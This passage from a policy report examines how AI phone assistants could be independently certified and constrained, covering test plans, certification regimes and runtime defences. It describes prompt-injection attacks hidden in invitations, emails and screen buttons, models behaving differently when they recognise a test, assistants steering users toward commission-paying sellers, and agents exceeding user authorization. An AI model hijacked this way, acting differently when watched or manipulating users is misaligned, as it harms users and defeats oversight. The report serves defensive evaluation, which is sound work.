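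### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports that the model's internal activity appeared to largely distinguish the two, but that Anthropic had seen only modest effects on its behaviour. The card for Claude Mythos 5 says such awareness is significant and "not always verbalized", so an examiner can't detect all of it by reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

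The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

An agent's ability to recognize a test may distort some results more than others. An assistant that spots an instruction planted in an invitation and ignores it has done what a user would want in real life. But if it notices only that the inbox holds six emails from people with obviously invented names, it might suspect that it is being watched and ask permission before buying a train ticket, then buy one without asking on a real phone. Tests of whether an agent stays within its instructions are therefore more exposed to this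 problem than tests of whether it ignores planted ones.

Examiners can reduce the clues that an assistant is being tested by filling the test phone with years of plausible mail, including spam and dull family messages. They can also compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with records of its real use, if the users agree. If it asks for confirmation in 95% of test purchases but only 60% of real ones, the test has overestimated how often it asks. Neither method can prove that a model can't distinguish a test from real use.

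### What a test for manipulation would measure

A program can test for prompt injection by checking whether the mail went to the attacker. Manipulation leaves no such clear trace, because the user may have made the choice willingly. A test has to compare that choice with the one the same user would have made with full information and no pressure, which nobody can observe directly.

Anthropic tests a related ability by placing a model in a simulated social media environment and telling it to run a campaign lasting several weeks, either to discourage people from voting or to inflame social divisions. The environment bans accounts and limits posting, as real platforms do. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 on the voting campaign and 28.5 on the social division campaign, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5. The models tested were versions with less training to refuse harmful requests,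 and the normal versions refused to take part.

Anthropic nevertheless calls the result inconclusive. The scores are so close to the maximum that the test barely distinguishes between strong models any more. Claude also simulated the targets, so the test can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or still hold the new belief a month later. Vetting a phone assistant also requires knowing whether it will steer its user without being asked to, but the test measures whether a model can run a campaign against strangers when ordered to.

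The experiments with sponsored flights and ebooks come closer to answering that question, and a certifier could adapt them. It would ask the assistant for a train ticket many times, keeping prices and times the same and changing only which company pays a commission. If the recommendation changes with the commission, the assistant is favouring whoever pays. A program can measure this without judging anybody's state of mind. The certifier would need to see the provider's commercial arrangements and alter them for the test, which providers may resist.

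A second stage would need human volunteers, who would choose with the assistant's help, learn about the commission afterwards and then have a chance to change their minds. The share who did so would be a rough measure of how far the assistant had led them away from their own preferences. It would miss people who are too embarrassed to admit a mistake. A certification test lasting a few weeks also can't measure slow influence on someone's opinions over a year of daily use.

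### A test plan for the meeting task

Bologa proposes three trials for this task. The plan below uses them and adds ordinary requests and a commission, so that it also covers mistakes and steering.

| Trial | What the examiner does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Asks for a new meeting time in many different wordings, some of them vague | The assistant writes to the wrong person, moves a hospital appointment or buys a ticket without asking |
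| Malicious invitation | Hides instructions in an invitation, an email or a chat notification | The assistant obeys them, whether or not it also moves the meeting |
| Unapproved transfer | Tempts the assistant with a scheduling service that the user has not approved | Any calendar entry or message reaches the service |
| Revoked permission | Withdraws access to the calendar halfway through the task | The assistant reads further entries or relies on a copy it has kept |
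| Commission | Changes which train company pays the provider | The recommendation changes although prices and times have not |

Each trial should use several hundred different inboxes, because repeating one inbox adds little information. If the assistant passes the revoked permission trial with all 300 of 300 inboxes, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The examiner should run the trials once through structured integration and once through screen automation, and score the two separately. In the trials with malicious invitations and unapproved transfers, an automated attacker and a team of people should both have time to adapt. An examiner could fit all this into the four weeks that the Android decision allows if the simulated phone is ready beforehand.

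Gemini should go through the same trials, but giving it the same list of attacks would not be enough for a fair comparison. According to Anthropic, models that were targets in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to them. Testing every assistant with attacks from the published research on Gemini would make Gemini look weaker than it is compared with its rivals, and using attacks developed on ChatGPT would do the same to ChatGPT. Attackers should therefore spend the same number of hours on each assistant, and whoever marks the results should not know which assistant produced them.

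Each assistant should be tested in the version that customers use, with its normal safeguards. The published result should name the main and fallback models and give the test date, the usefulness scores, the success rates for one try and for many, and the margin of error. If ChatGPT fails 6 of 300 trials and Gemini fails 4, the difference could easily be chance, yet a limit of 5 would admit Gemini and exclude ChatGPT. Google should therefore have to set the limit before anyone sees the results, and an assistant that narrowly fails should get more trials before it is refused.

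## Who could certify agents independently

A test plan like this needs a tester who gains nothing from the result. Android's trusted certification authorities don't exist yet, but banks, chip makers and websites have relied on outside certifiers for years. Their arrangements differ in who sets the standard, who pays for the check, who can refuse or withdraw approval, and who bears the loss if an approved product does harm.

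### Open banking

A bank that has to admit an outside payment app is in much the same position as Google. It holds the customer's data, offers a competing service and is the first place customers call when money goes missing. Since 2018, the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has prevented banks from choosing which competitors can access accounts. If the customer agrees, the bank must give access to two kinds of authorised firm. An account information service reads the account, for example to show balances from several banks in one app. A payment initiation service starts a transfer from somewhere outside the bank, such as an online shop's checkout page.

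The financial regulator in the firm's home country decides whether to authorise it. The firm must submit a business plan, describe its security and show that its managers are fit to run it. Both kinds of firm need insurance against claims, and a payment initiator also needs €50,000 in capital. These conditions are most useful against dishonest companies, which a software test may miss.

An authorised firm presents a digital certificate whenever it connects to a bank. The EU's technical rules, in the chapter *Common and secure open standards of communication*, require the certificate to include the firm's authorisation number, its role and the name of its regulator. The bank's computer can then check automatically whether a firm may start payments or only read accounts. Cryptomathic, which sells cryptographic software, says the issuer must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if the regulator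 sends an authenticated request, but the deadline doesn't apply if the regulator only reports a change in its register. Android could check assistants the same way, with a certificate listing the restricted features each one may use.

A bank may refuse an authorised firm access only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. The European Banking Authority (EBA) discusses a borderline case in *ASPSP restricting access for TPPs who embeds the redirect*. Some payment firms had placed a bank's login page inside their own interface, where customers typed their passwords. The EBA found that this broke the technical rules if the bank's instructions didn't allow it. If the bank then concluded from its monitoring that someone other than the customer was logging in, it could deny access.

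Under a reform nearing adoption, whose agreed text the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026, a bank that blocks a firm would have to tell the customer why, unless security reasons or other law prevent this. It would also have to report the incident immediately to the regulator, which would then assess the case. The passages that Wolters Kluwer quotes on Google's power to suspend an assistant include no such review by a regulator, and Google appoints the body that hears appeals.

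The text also lists obstacles that banks may not create. For example, they may not require an extra registration, check the permission a customer has given a payment firm, or ask the customer to authenticate more often than in the bank's own app. Measures against suspected fraud are legal unless they are on this list. Lawmakers could write a similar list for phones, which would be easier to enforce than a general ban on friction.

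Customers will get a dashboard showing which firms have continuing access to their data, which data each firm can access, for what purpose, and the dates it used that access. Customers can withdraw access there at any time. The firm must then stop using the data and, after at least 48 hours, delete them unless the customer chooses otherwise. The bank may not use discouraging language or prompt customers to withdraw. A phone could offer a similar dashboard for assistants, showing, for example, that one last read the calendar on Tuesday.

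Open banking's refund rules are what Android's certification most clearly lacks. If a payment initiation service takes €300 from an account without the customer's authorisation, the bank must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day. The payment service then has to prove that, within its part of the process, the payment was authorised, correctly recorded and unaffected by a fault. If it is liable, it must compensate the bank. The customer may lose up to €50 if a thief used stolen credentials, and may bear the whole loss if they were grossly negligent or committed fraud.

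AI agents make "authorised" harder to define. If a user tells an assistant to sort out the train and it buys a €300 ticket for the wrong day, the user did ask it to buy something. The reform helps somewhat, because proof that the customer authenticated will not necessarily prove that they authorised the payment. But it doesn't define how general an instruction to an agent can be and still authorise a payment.

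The reform also covers some payments that a fraudster persuaded the customer to approve. A consumer gets a full refund if the fraudster posed as the consumer's own bank through communication channels attributed to the bank, unless the consumer was grossly negligent. A consumer deceived by a caller posing as the assistant's maker wouldn't have this right. According to Linklaters, online platforms will have to compensate payment firms that refunded victims if the platforms knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

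None of this is law yet. Negotiators held their final political meeting on 26 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Confirmation of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2026). The Council adopted the package by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still had to hold its second reading, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The regulation will take effect in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. If it is published in early 2027, most customers will not have these rights until the second half of 2028.

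Open banking is a good model for deciding who gets access, but a payment initiator's technical task is much narrower than an AI agent's. The reform forbids payment initiators to change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction, whereas people use an agent so that it can choose which train to book and which seller to use.

### Accredited laboratories

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as chips, smart cards and operating systems. The developer first writes a "security target", which lists the threats the product should resist and the protections it has. An accredited laboratory examines the design and tries to break in. A separate certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue a certificate. The developer normally chooses and pays the laboratory.

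The EU has run its own version, EUCC, since February 2025. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and the higher one requires laboratories to attempt more skilled attacks. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw it. National authorities supervise the scheme.

A certificate covers only what the developer claimed in the security target, so an assistant could pass against a target that doesn't mention malicious invitations. A "protection profile" reduces this problem by setting a common target for a whole type of product. Kleidermacher and Liderman mention one that ETSI has written for consumer phones, which covers such things as keeping stored data separate and protecting the phone's start-up software. Experts could write a similar profile for assistants, and every laboratory would then test against the same threats.

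Even a demanding evaluation can miss a flaw for years. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab described EUCLEAK, a weakness in Infineon's security chips that allowed an attacker with physical access to extract a secret key. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. Those chips changed little after certification, but a leading AI model may be obsolete within ten weeks, so a five-year certificate for an assistant's behaviour would be worthless. Common Criteria could work for the parts of an assistant that stay the same, such as its handling of passwords.

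### Notified bodies under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) of 2024 sets security requirements for nearly all connected hardware and software sold in the EU. The manufacturer must assess the risks, fix vulnerabilities during a support period and declare that the product complies. The law also covers remote processing that the product needs in order to function, if the manufacturer is responsible for that processing. It can therefore cover an assistant's servers as well as its phone app, though it is less clear how it applies when a start-up rents its model from another company.

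Most manufacturers may assess their own products. Some product types that the law classes as important or critical need an outside check, often from a notified body, a laboratory or certifier that a member state has approved for this work. Operating systems are in the lower class of important products, where a manufacturer that fully applies the relevant European standard can still certify itself. That class also includes "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". An ordinary phone assistant probably isn't in that class, so its provider could declare compliance without an outside test.

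The manufacturer pays the notified body, but the CRA includes rules meant to limit the resulting pressure. The pay of the body's managers and assessors must not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results. The body must carry liability insurance and must not have designed the product it assesses. It can refuse or withdraw its certificate, and public authorities can order a dangerous product off the market. For the most serious breaches, they can fine the manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

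An injured person may still struggle to recover money from a certifier. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone although a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the devices, though it had to act on evidence that something was wrong. Patients could sue it only if national law allowed them to. Anyone who wants certifiers of AI agents to make surprise checks should therefore write that duty into the rules.

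The maker's liability also has a gap, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. The directive covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a person can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed private data. A user whose assistant deleted family photographs might have a claim, but one whose assistant paid a fake shop €300 would have to rely on payment or contract law.

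### Industry schemes and seals

Google and three security companies founded the App Defense Alliance in 2019 to find malicious apps. It now belongs to the Linux Foundation's family of projects, and Google, Meta and Microsoft help run it. The alliance publishes security requirements for mobile apps and cloud services, and authorised laboratories test apps and services against them.

Google already uses such assessments to control access to Gmail. Outside services that ask for broad access and handle the data on their own servers need a regular security assessment, which the developer pays for. When Google introduced the requirement, it warned that the price could reach $75,000 or more, but cheaper assessments have since appeared. The assessment covers matters such as how the service stores data and controls logins, but it was not designed to test whether an AI agent obeys instructions in the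 emails it reads.

A private scheme can change quickly, which suits agents better than a law that takes three years to revise. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires repeated technical tests and is linked to insurance. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if it approves careless products, so it has a reason to be strict. However, that reason covers only losses that customers can claim for, and a slightly worse train recommendation might never lead to a claim.

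| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who pays for the check | Who can refuse or revoke | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open banking | EU lawmakers and the European Banking Authority | The payment firm | The national regulator; a bank can block fraudulent access | The bank refunds first and can recover from a liable payment firm |
| EU Common Criteria scheme | International standards bodies; profiles for product types | The developer | The certification body, under national supervision | Mostly the developer or user, under ordinary law |
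| Cyber Resilience Act | EU lawmakers and European standards bodies | The manufacturer | The notified body, where one is needed; public authorities | The manufacturer can face fines; victims rely on other law |
| App Defense Alliance | Member companies, including Google | The developer | The platform that requires the assessment | Mostly the developer or user, under ordinary law |

Only open banking refunds the customer quickly and settles afterwards which company was at fault. This matters for agents because users can't see the records that would show what went wrong.

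### How payment affects a certifier's judgement

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Each plant normally chose and paid the private auditor who measured its emissions. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Another team repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

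Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to better auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

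The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Repeating a test of an agent would also be harder than measuring smoke from the same chimney again. But the design would be easy to copy. Each applicant could pay a standard fee into a fund, a lottery could choose its laboratory, and a second laboratory could repeat one assessment in five. If only two or three laboratories had the necessary skills, the lottery would achieve less and the repeated tests would matter more.

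An assistant's provider would want lenient results, as the Gujarat auditors' clients did. But a laboratory that needs Google's approval to stay in the programme would also face a pressure those auditors didn't, and might be too strict with Google's competitors. A lottery would weaken only the provider's influence. To weaken Google's, someone else would have to approve the laboratories.

A lenient certifier can also attract untrustworthy customers. Edelman studied this in *Adverse selection in online 'trust' certifications* (2011), using automated tests by the security company SiteAdvisor, which he advised. SiteAdvisor looked for practices such as sending spam or distributing harmful downloads. It rated 5.4% of the websites with a seal from the privacy company TRUSTe as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites in his sample. This is probably because a dubious site gains more from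 a seal than a famous shop does, and TRUSTe's requirements didn't keep enough dubious sites out. Sites with the Better Business Bureau's stricter privacy seal did slightly better than average.

Edelman's figures show that a customer who relied on TRUSTe's seal would have been more likely to choose a bad site, but not that a seal makes a company behave worse. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission also accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews that it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

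Certifiers can fail through poor security as well as poor incentives. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. The security company Fox-IT found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, which let an eavesdropper read supposedly private traffic. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not disclose it, and the public learned of it only after an Iranian user noticed a browser warning in August.

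DigiNotar had passed regular audits. Google wasn't its customer, but browsers accepted certificates from any authority on their list, so the weakest one endangered everybody. If Android accepts certificates from five laboratories, a dishonest provider likewise needs to get past only one. Browser makers later required public logs of website certificates, so anyone can look for false ones. A public register listing each certified assistant, the version tested and the laboratory that tested it would make a lenient laboratory easier to spot.

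Removing DigiNotar was also awkward, because the Dutch government used its certificates. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September. The rules for Android should establish in advance what happens to assistants whose certifier loses its approval, for example by giving them a few weeks to pass another certifier's test.

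### Standards for agents in late 2026

An independent certifier may still have no good standard to apply. ETSI's December 2025 baseline for the security of AI models and systems contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from its design to the end of its use, including training staff, recording where data came from and monitoring the system. A certifier could use it to check whether a company is careful, but it doesn't specify how many planted instructions an assistant must resist.

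The US standards agency NIST began work specifically on agents in January 2026. EPICENTER presents this as evidence that existing frameworks don't deal with prompt injection at the agent level. The NIST document it cites is a request for information, in which the agency asked outsiders about the risks and possible defences. It is a useful start, but it sets no requirements that a laboratory could test a product against.

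Standards under the Cyber Resilience Act are more advanced for operating systems than for assistants. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite a draft ETSI standard, EN 304 626, which covers access control, availability and the separation of programs in memory. Such a standard could require Android to enforce an assistant's permissions properly, but it would not specify how a laboratory should test the assistant's judgement when it reads a suspicious calendar entry.

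The CRA applies in stages. Its rules on notified bodies took effect on 11 June 2026. Since 11 September, manufacturers have had to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning about it. The main security requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027, more than four months after Google's deadline for opening most of the Android features. The first certifiers of Android assistants will therefore have to work mainly from Google's terms, general security standards and their own experience.

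### Does the Cyber Resilience Act conflict with the DMA?

EPICENTER argues that the two laws are "structurally irreconcilable" when they apply to the same system functions. The DMA requires Google to give outside assistants the access that Gemini has, while the CRA, on EPICENTER's reading, allows outsiders only the minimum access they need. Kleidermacher and Liderman quote a similar argument from the testing company DEKRA, which says the CRA aims to keep a device's exposure "to a minimum".

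EPICENTER overstates what the CRA requires. The essential requirements don't mention least privilege, the principle of giving each program only the access its work requires. They require a manufacturer to "limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces", based on a risk assessment. A manufacturer can do that without closing its interfaces to competitors. Least privilege doesn't favour Google's own products either. If an assistant needs the calendar and the inbox to move a meeting, the principle supports giving it access to both but not to the photographs, whether the assistant is Gemini or ChatGPT.

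Kleidermacher and Liderman add that manufacturers must ensure third-party components don't compromise a product's security. That duty concerns components the manufacturer builds into its own product. An assistant that the user downloads is normally a separate product, whose own provider must comply with the CRA. The DMA also requires Google to obey cybersecurity law when it opens Android, so the natural reading is that Google must find a way to do both.

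Some tension remains because every additional program with deep access is another possible target, even if Google builds the interface well. The most likely conflict concerns live microphone, camera and screen data, which Google must offer to uncertified assistants. If a sound risk assessment under the CRA showed that no warning or technical limit could make this access safe, Google would have a serious argument for requiring certification for that data too. EPICENTER's comparison of the two laws is too general to serve as such an assessment.

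EPICENTER itself proposes tying deep system access to CRA certification, which also suggests that the conflict can be resolved. The advantage is that neither Google nor the assistant's provider would write the rules, and public authorities could enforce them against both. But most products under the CRA need only the manufacturer's declaration, so a start-up could end up approving its own assistant. Without a standard for agents, even a notified body might do little more than check the company's vulnerability procedures. Waiting for the main requirements to apply would also delay access until December 2027.

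A more practical option would be to use the CRA's certifiers without relying on a CRA declaration as the test. A notified body has already shown a member state that it is competent and independent, so Google would have less reason to select its own laboratories. The body would also have to pass a check of its skill with agents, because experience in testing routers is poor preparation for testing resistance to prompt injection.

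Several of the companies whose staff signed Google's post could sell this work. TrustCB describes itself as a certification body for EUCC and a notified body for the CRA, and DEKRA, NowSecure and Leviathan have done assessments for the App Defense Alliance. Their experience makes their warnings worth hearing, but they would gain customers if the Commission extended certification to the six open features, whether Google or an independent body made the final decision.

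### What access and publication rights an evaluator needs

Developers of the most capable AI models have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These arrangements are voluntary and cover broader dangers than a phone assistant's mistakes, but their terms show what can limit an evaluator even after it has access.

Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and that being independent means not owning shares in the company they examine. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs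 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. That may well be true, but the redactions prevent readers from checking whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

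METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A certifier of phone assistants should have the same right. Otherwise a provider could remove an embarrassing result from a report without the public knowing that anything was missing.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors and sets rules for the scope of their work, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)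 found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

The length of the work also differs. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, with access to defined parts of its training, testing and internal use of models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. An assessor without that right might have to publish a favourable result without mentioning that it never saw the most important system.

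Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier, that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls, and that models may recognise a test. Apollo sells evaluation expertise and monitoring software, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. The point about procedures is still convincing for phone assistants, because a laboratory can't tell from a simulated inbox whether the provider deletes users' messages, investigates strange purchases or can switch off a hijacked assistant at night.

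A certifier of assistants would need only some of the access that METR has. It could decide whether Claude may search an Android phone without seeing how Anthropic trains its next model. It would need the version that customers use, the assistant's standing instructions, records of incidents and updates, and details of any payments from shops that the assistant might recommend. It would also need Google's data on how the assistant behaves on real phones. If Google withheld those data, it could later use them to suspend the assistant for a fault that the certifier had no fair chance to find.

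The certifier can publish less than it sees. It could give the provider the full text of a successful attack and wait for a repair before publishing it. It should publish the scores and the final decision immediately, because they don't help an attacker much. If the provider or Google wanted more removed, a public authority could settle the dispute, and the report could state how much was missing. A refused applicant should see all the evidence against its own product. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A second laboratory can repeat a test only if the first has kept the exact version, settings and attacks. The certifier's contract should therefore require the provider to keep that version available until the time for an appeal has passed.

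## Limiting what an agent can do while it runs

Certification uses test results to predict how an assistant will behave later. The operating system can also limit what the assistant does while it runs, as Android's sandbox already does when it stops a torch app from reading the user's email. The assistant requests each action, and the operating system either carries it out or blocks it. These limits still apply when an update replaces the model that a laboratory tested.

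### Permissions for one task

Ordinary permissions are too broad for an agent. A calendar permission covers every entry for as long as the user leaves it on. To move a meeting in response to a colleague's message, an assistant needs only that message, the list of attendees, the free hours in the next two weeks and permission to write to the attendees. A phone could grant exactly that access and cancel it when the task ends. It could also tell the assistant which hours are free without revealing that a busy hour is a hospital appointment.

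Phones already have simple versions of this. Since 2020, Android has let users share their location, microphone or camera just once, and photo pickers give an app only the pictures the user chooses. In these cases the user decides what to share, but with an agent, software has to translate a request like "find a new time" into a list of permissions. If the model does this after reading the colleague's email, an instruction hidden in the email can lead it to request wider access. It is safer for the phone to set the list from the user's request alone, and to ask for the user's approval if the assistant later needs more.

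Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of the three things that make prompt injection most dangerous: exposure to outsiders' text, access to private data and the power to act. Moving a meeting requires all three, so a person would have to approve at least one step. The rule is also a reason to split up errands, since the part of the assistant that compares train fares on sellers' websites needs the travel dates but not the inbox.

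The phone can also reduce the harm from an assistant's mistakes. It could hold outgoing emails for a minute, keep deleted calendar entries for a month and limit spending to €50 per errand. These safeguards work without anyone vetting the assistant's provider, though a fake shop could still charge up to €50.

### Keeping outsiders' text away from the plan

Narrow permissions reduce what a hijacked assistant can do. Some researchers want to prevent the hijacking itself by changing how the assistant is built. The best-known design, CaMeL, uses two language models and an ordinary program that supervises them. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

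The first model receives the user's request but never an email or a calendar entry. It writes the plan as a short piece of code that finds the colleague's message, extracts the names and dates, looks for a gap, moves the entry, and writes to the attendees. An interpreter then runs the code one step at a time.

When a step requires understanding an email, the interpreter passes the text to the second model. This model has no tools and can only return the kind of answer the plan specifies, such as a date. An instruction in the email such as "forward last month's mail" therefore fails, because the second model can't forward anything and the plan has no forwarding step. The attacker can still make the second model return a wrong date or address.

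To deal with wrong answers, the interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks these records against a set of rules. One rule might let the assistant send a document only to people who already have access to it. If an address came from a stranger's invitation, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. But if the interpreter has no flaw, planted instructions can't add a step to the plan, however the attacker words them. Filters and special training don't guarantee this, which is why adaptive attackers beat most of them.

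The guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from making the assistant give the user a false summary, because that requires no forbidden action. Somebody also has to write the rules, and bad rules either let harmful actions through or interrupt the user constantly. CaMeL works least well when the next step depends on what an email says. If the colleague's email says "ask Priya to book a room first", the model that made the plan won't have seen that request, so the assistant must either ignore it or ask the user what to do.

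Later work has spread the idea and shown its drawbacks more clearly. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) described six patterns that restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. They doubted that a general-purpose agent could offer reliable guarantees with current language models. Google added a partial version of this approach to Chrome in December 2025. A second model checks each proposed action against the user's goal without seeing the web page's content, which makes it harder to manipulate through the page. But the checker is still a language model and offers no proof that an action is safe.

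Screen automation is harder to protect because an agent normally has to look at the screen before it can choose what to press. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Mullins and colleagues had a model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and an attacker could disguise a button so that the agent followed a branch that the plan allowed but the user didn't want. These weaknesses are another reason to prefer structured integration on Android to screen automation.

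Google's certification terms would be better if they required a level of protection rather than a specific design like CaMeL, which Gemini would also have to adopt.

### What people do with permission prompts

All these designs sometimes have to prompt the user, and people don't read most of the prompts on their phones. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the list of permissions that Android then displayed before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during an installation, and 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about its meaning.

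Android later began requesting permission when an app first needs access, which gives the user more context. Bonné and colleagues (2017) followed 157 users of this newer system and found that they refused about one request in six. Users may want to refuse more. In an earlier field study, *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues showed 36 people what their apps had been accessing, and the participants said they would have blocked more than a third of it. The two studies had different participants and measured different things, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

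Repeating warnings makes the problem worse. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings and found that activity in visual processing areas fell sharply the second time a warning appeared. Varying the warning's appearance slowed the decline.

People do respond to some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about a website's security certificate, which are often false alarms. In both Chrome and Firefox, users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. Warnings about serious dangers can work if they are rare, but frequent false alarms teach people to click through.

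Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Many were surely harmless, but a harmful one could slip through. In a separate study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. They were mostly programmers, who can recognise a dangerous command better than most people can recognise a dangerous phone setting.

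Requiring the user to confirm every step would also remove the reason to have an agent. Moving a meeting with four attendees might take 12 steps, such as searching the inbox, opening the message, reading two weeks of the calendar, checking a chat and writing to each person. Answering 12 prompts carefully would take at least as long as moving the meeting by hand. Someone who gives an assistant five such errands a day would see 60 prompts and would soon stop reading them.

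A phone should ask the user to confirm only steps that are hard to undo or that don't fit the request, such as a payment or a message to a stranger. The operating system should write and display the question itself, taking details such as the recipient and amount from the action it is about to carry out. An assistant then can't get consent the way the researcher did in the notification attack on Gemini, by placing a harmless question beside a request the user didn't notice.

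Software can also approve some actions in the user's place. Anthropic built a classifier that lets Claude Code proceed with routine actions and blocks suspicious ones. In Anthropic's own test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user had authorized. That miss rate is too high for bank transfers, but the classifier may still be better than a tired user who approves nearly everything.

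### Activity the user can see and stop

Phones already show a small dot when an app uses the microphone or camera. An assistant that works in a hidden window needs a more informative indicator, such as the line "writing to Anna about Thursday" with a button to stop the task. Few people will watch every task, but a visible indicator still makes it harder for a dishonest provider to listen unnoticed.

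To help users investigate when something goes wrong, the phone could log what the assistant opened, which request it was working on, what it sent and who approved it. The assistant must not be able to edit this log. A user who finds a strange email in the sent folder could then learn whether the assistant misread the request or followed an instruction in an invitation. Attackers would have reason to seek the log, since it describes the user's life in detail. It should stay on the phone and leave out message content unless the user decides to share it with an investigator.

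Revocation has to take effect immediately, even in the middle of a task. If the user withdraws calendar access, the phone can refuse the next attempt to read an entry, but it can't retrieve entries the assistant has already sent to its provider's servers.

Limits enforced on the phone also offer little protection against an assistant that steers its user. If the provider takes a commission from one train company, the assistant can buy that company's ticket while staying within its permissions and the price limit. A certifier still has to detect this kind of steering.

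### Apple withholds Siri AI from EU iPhones

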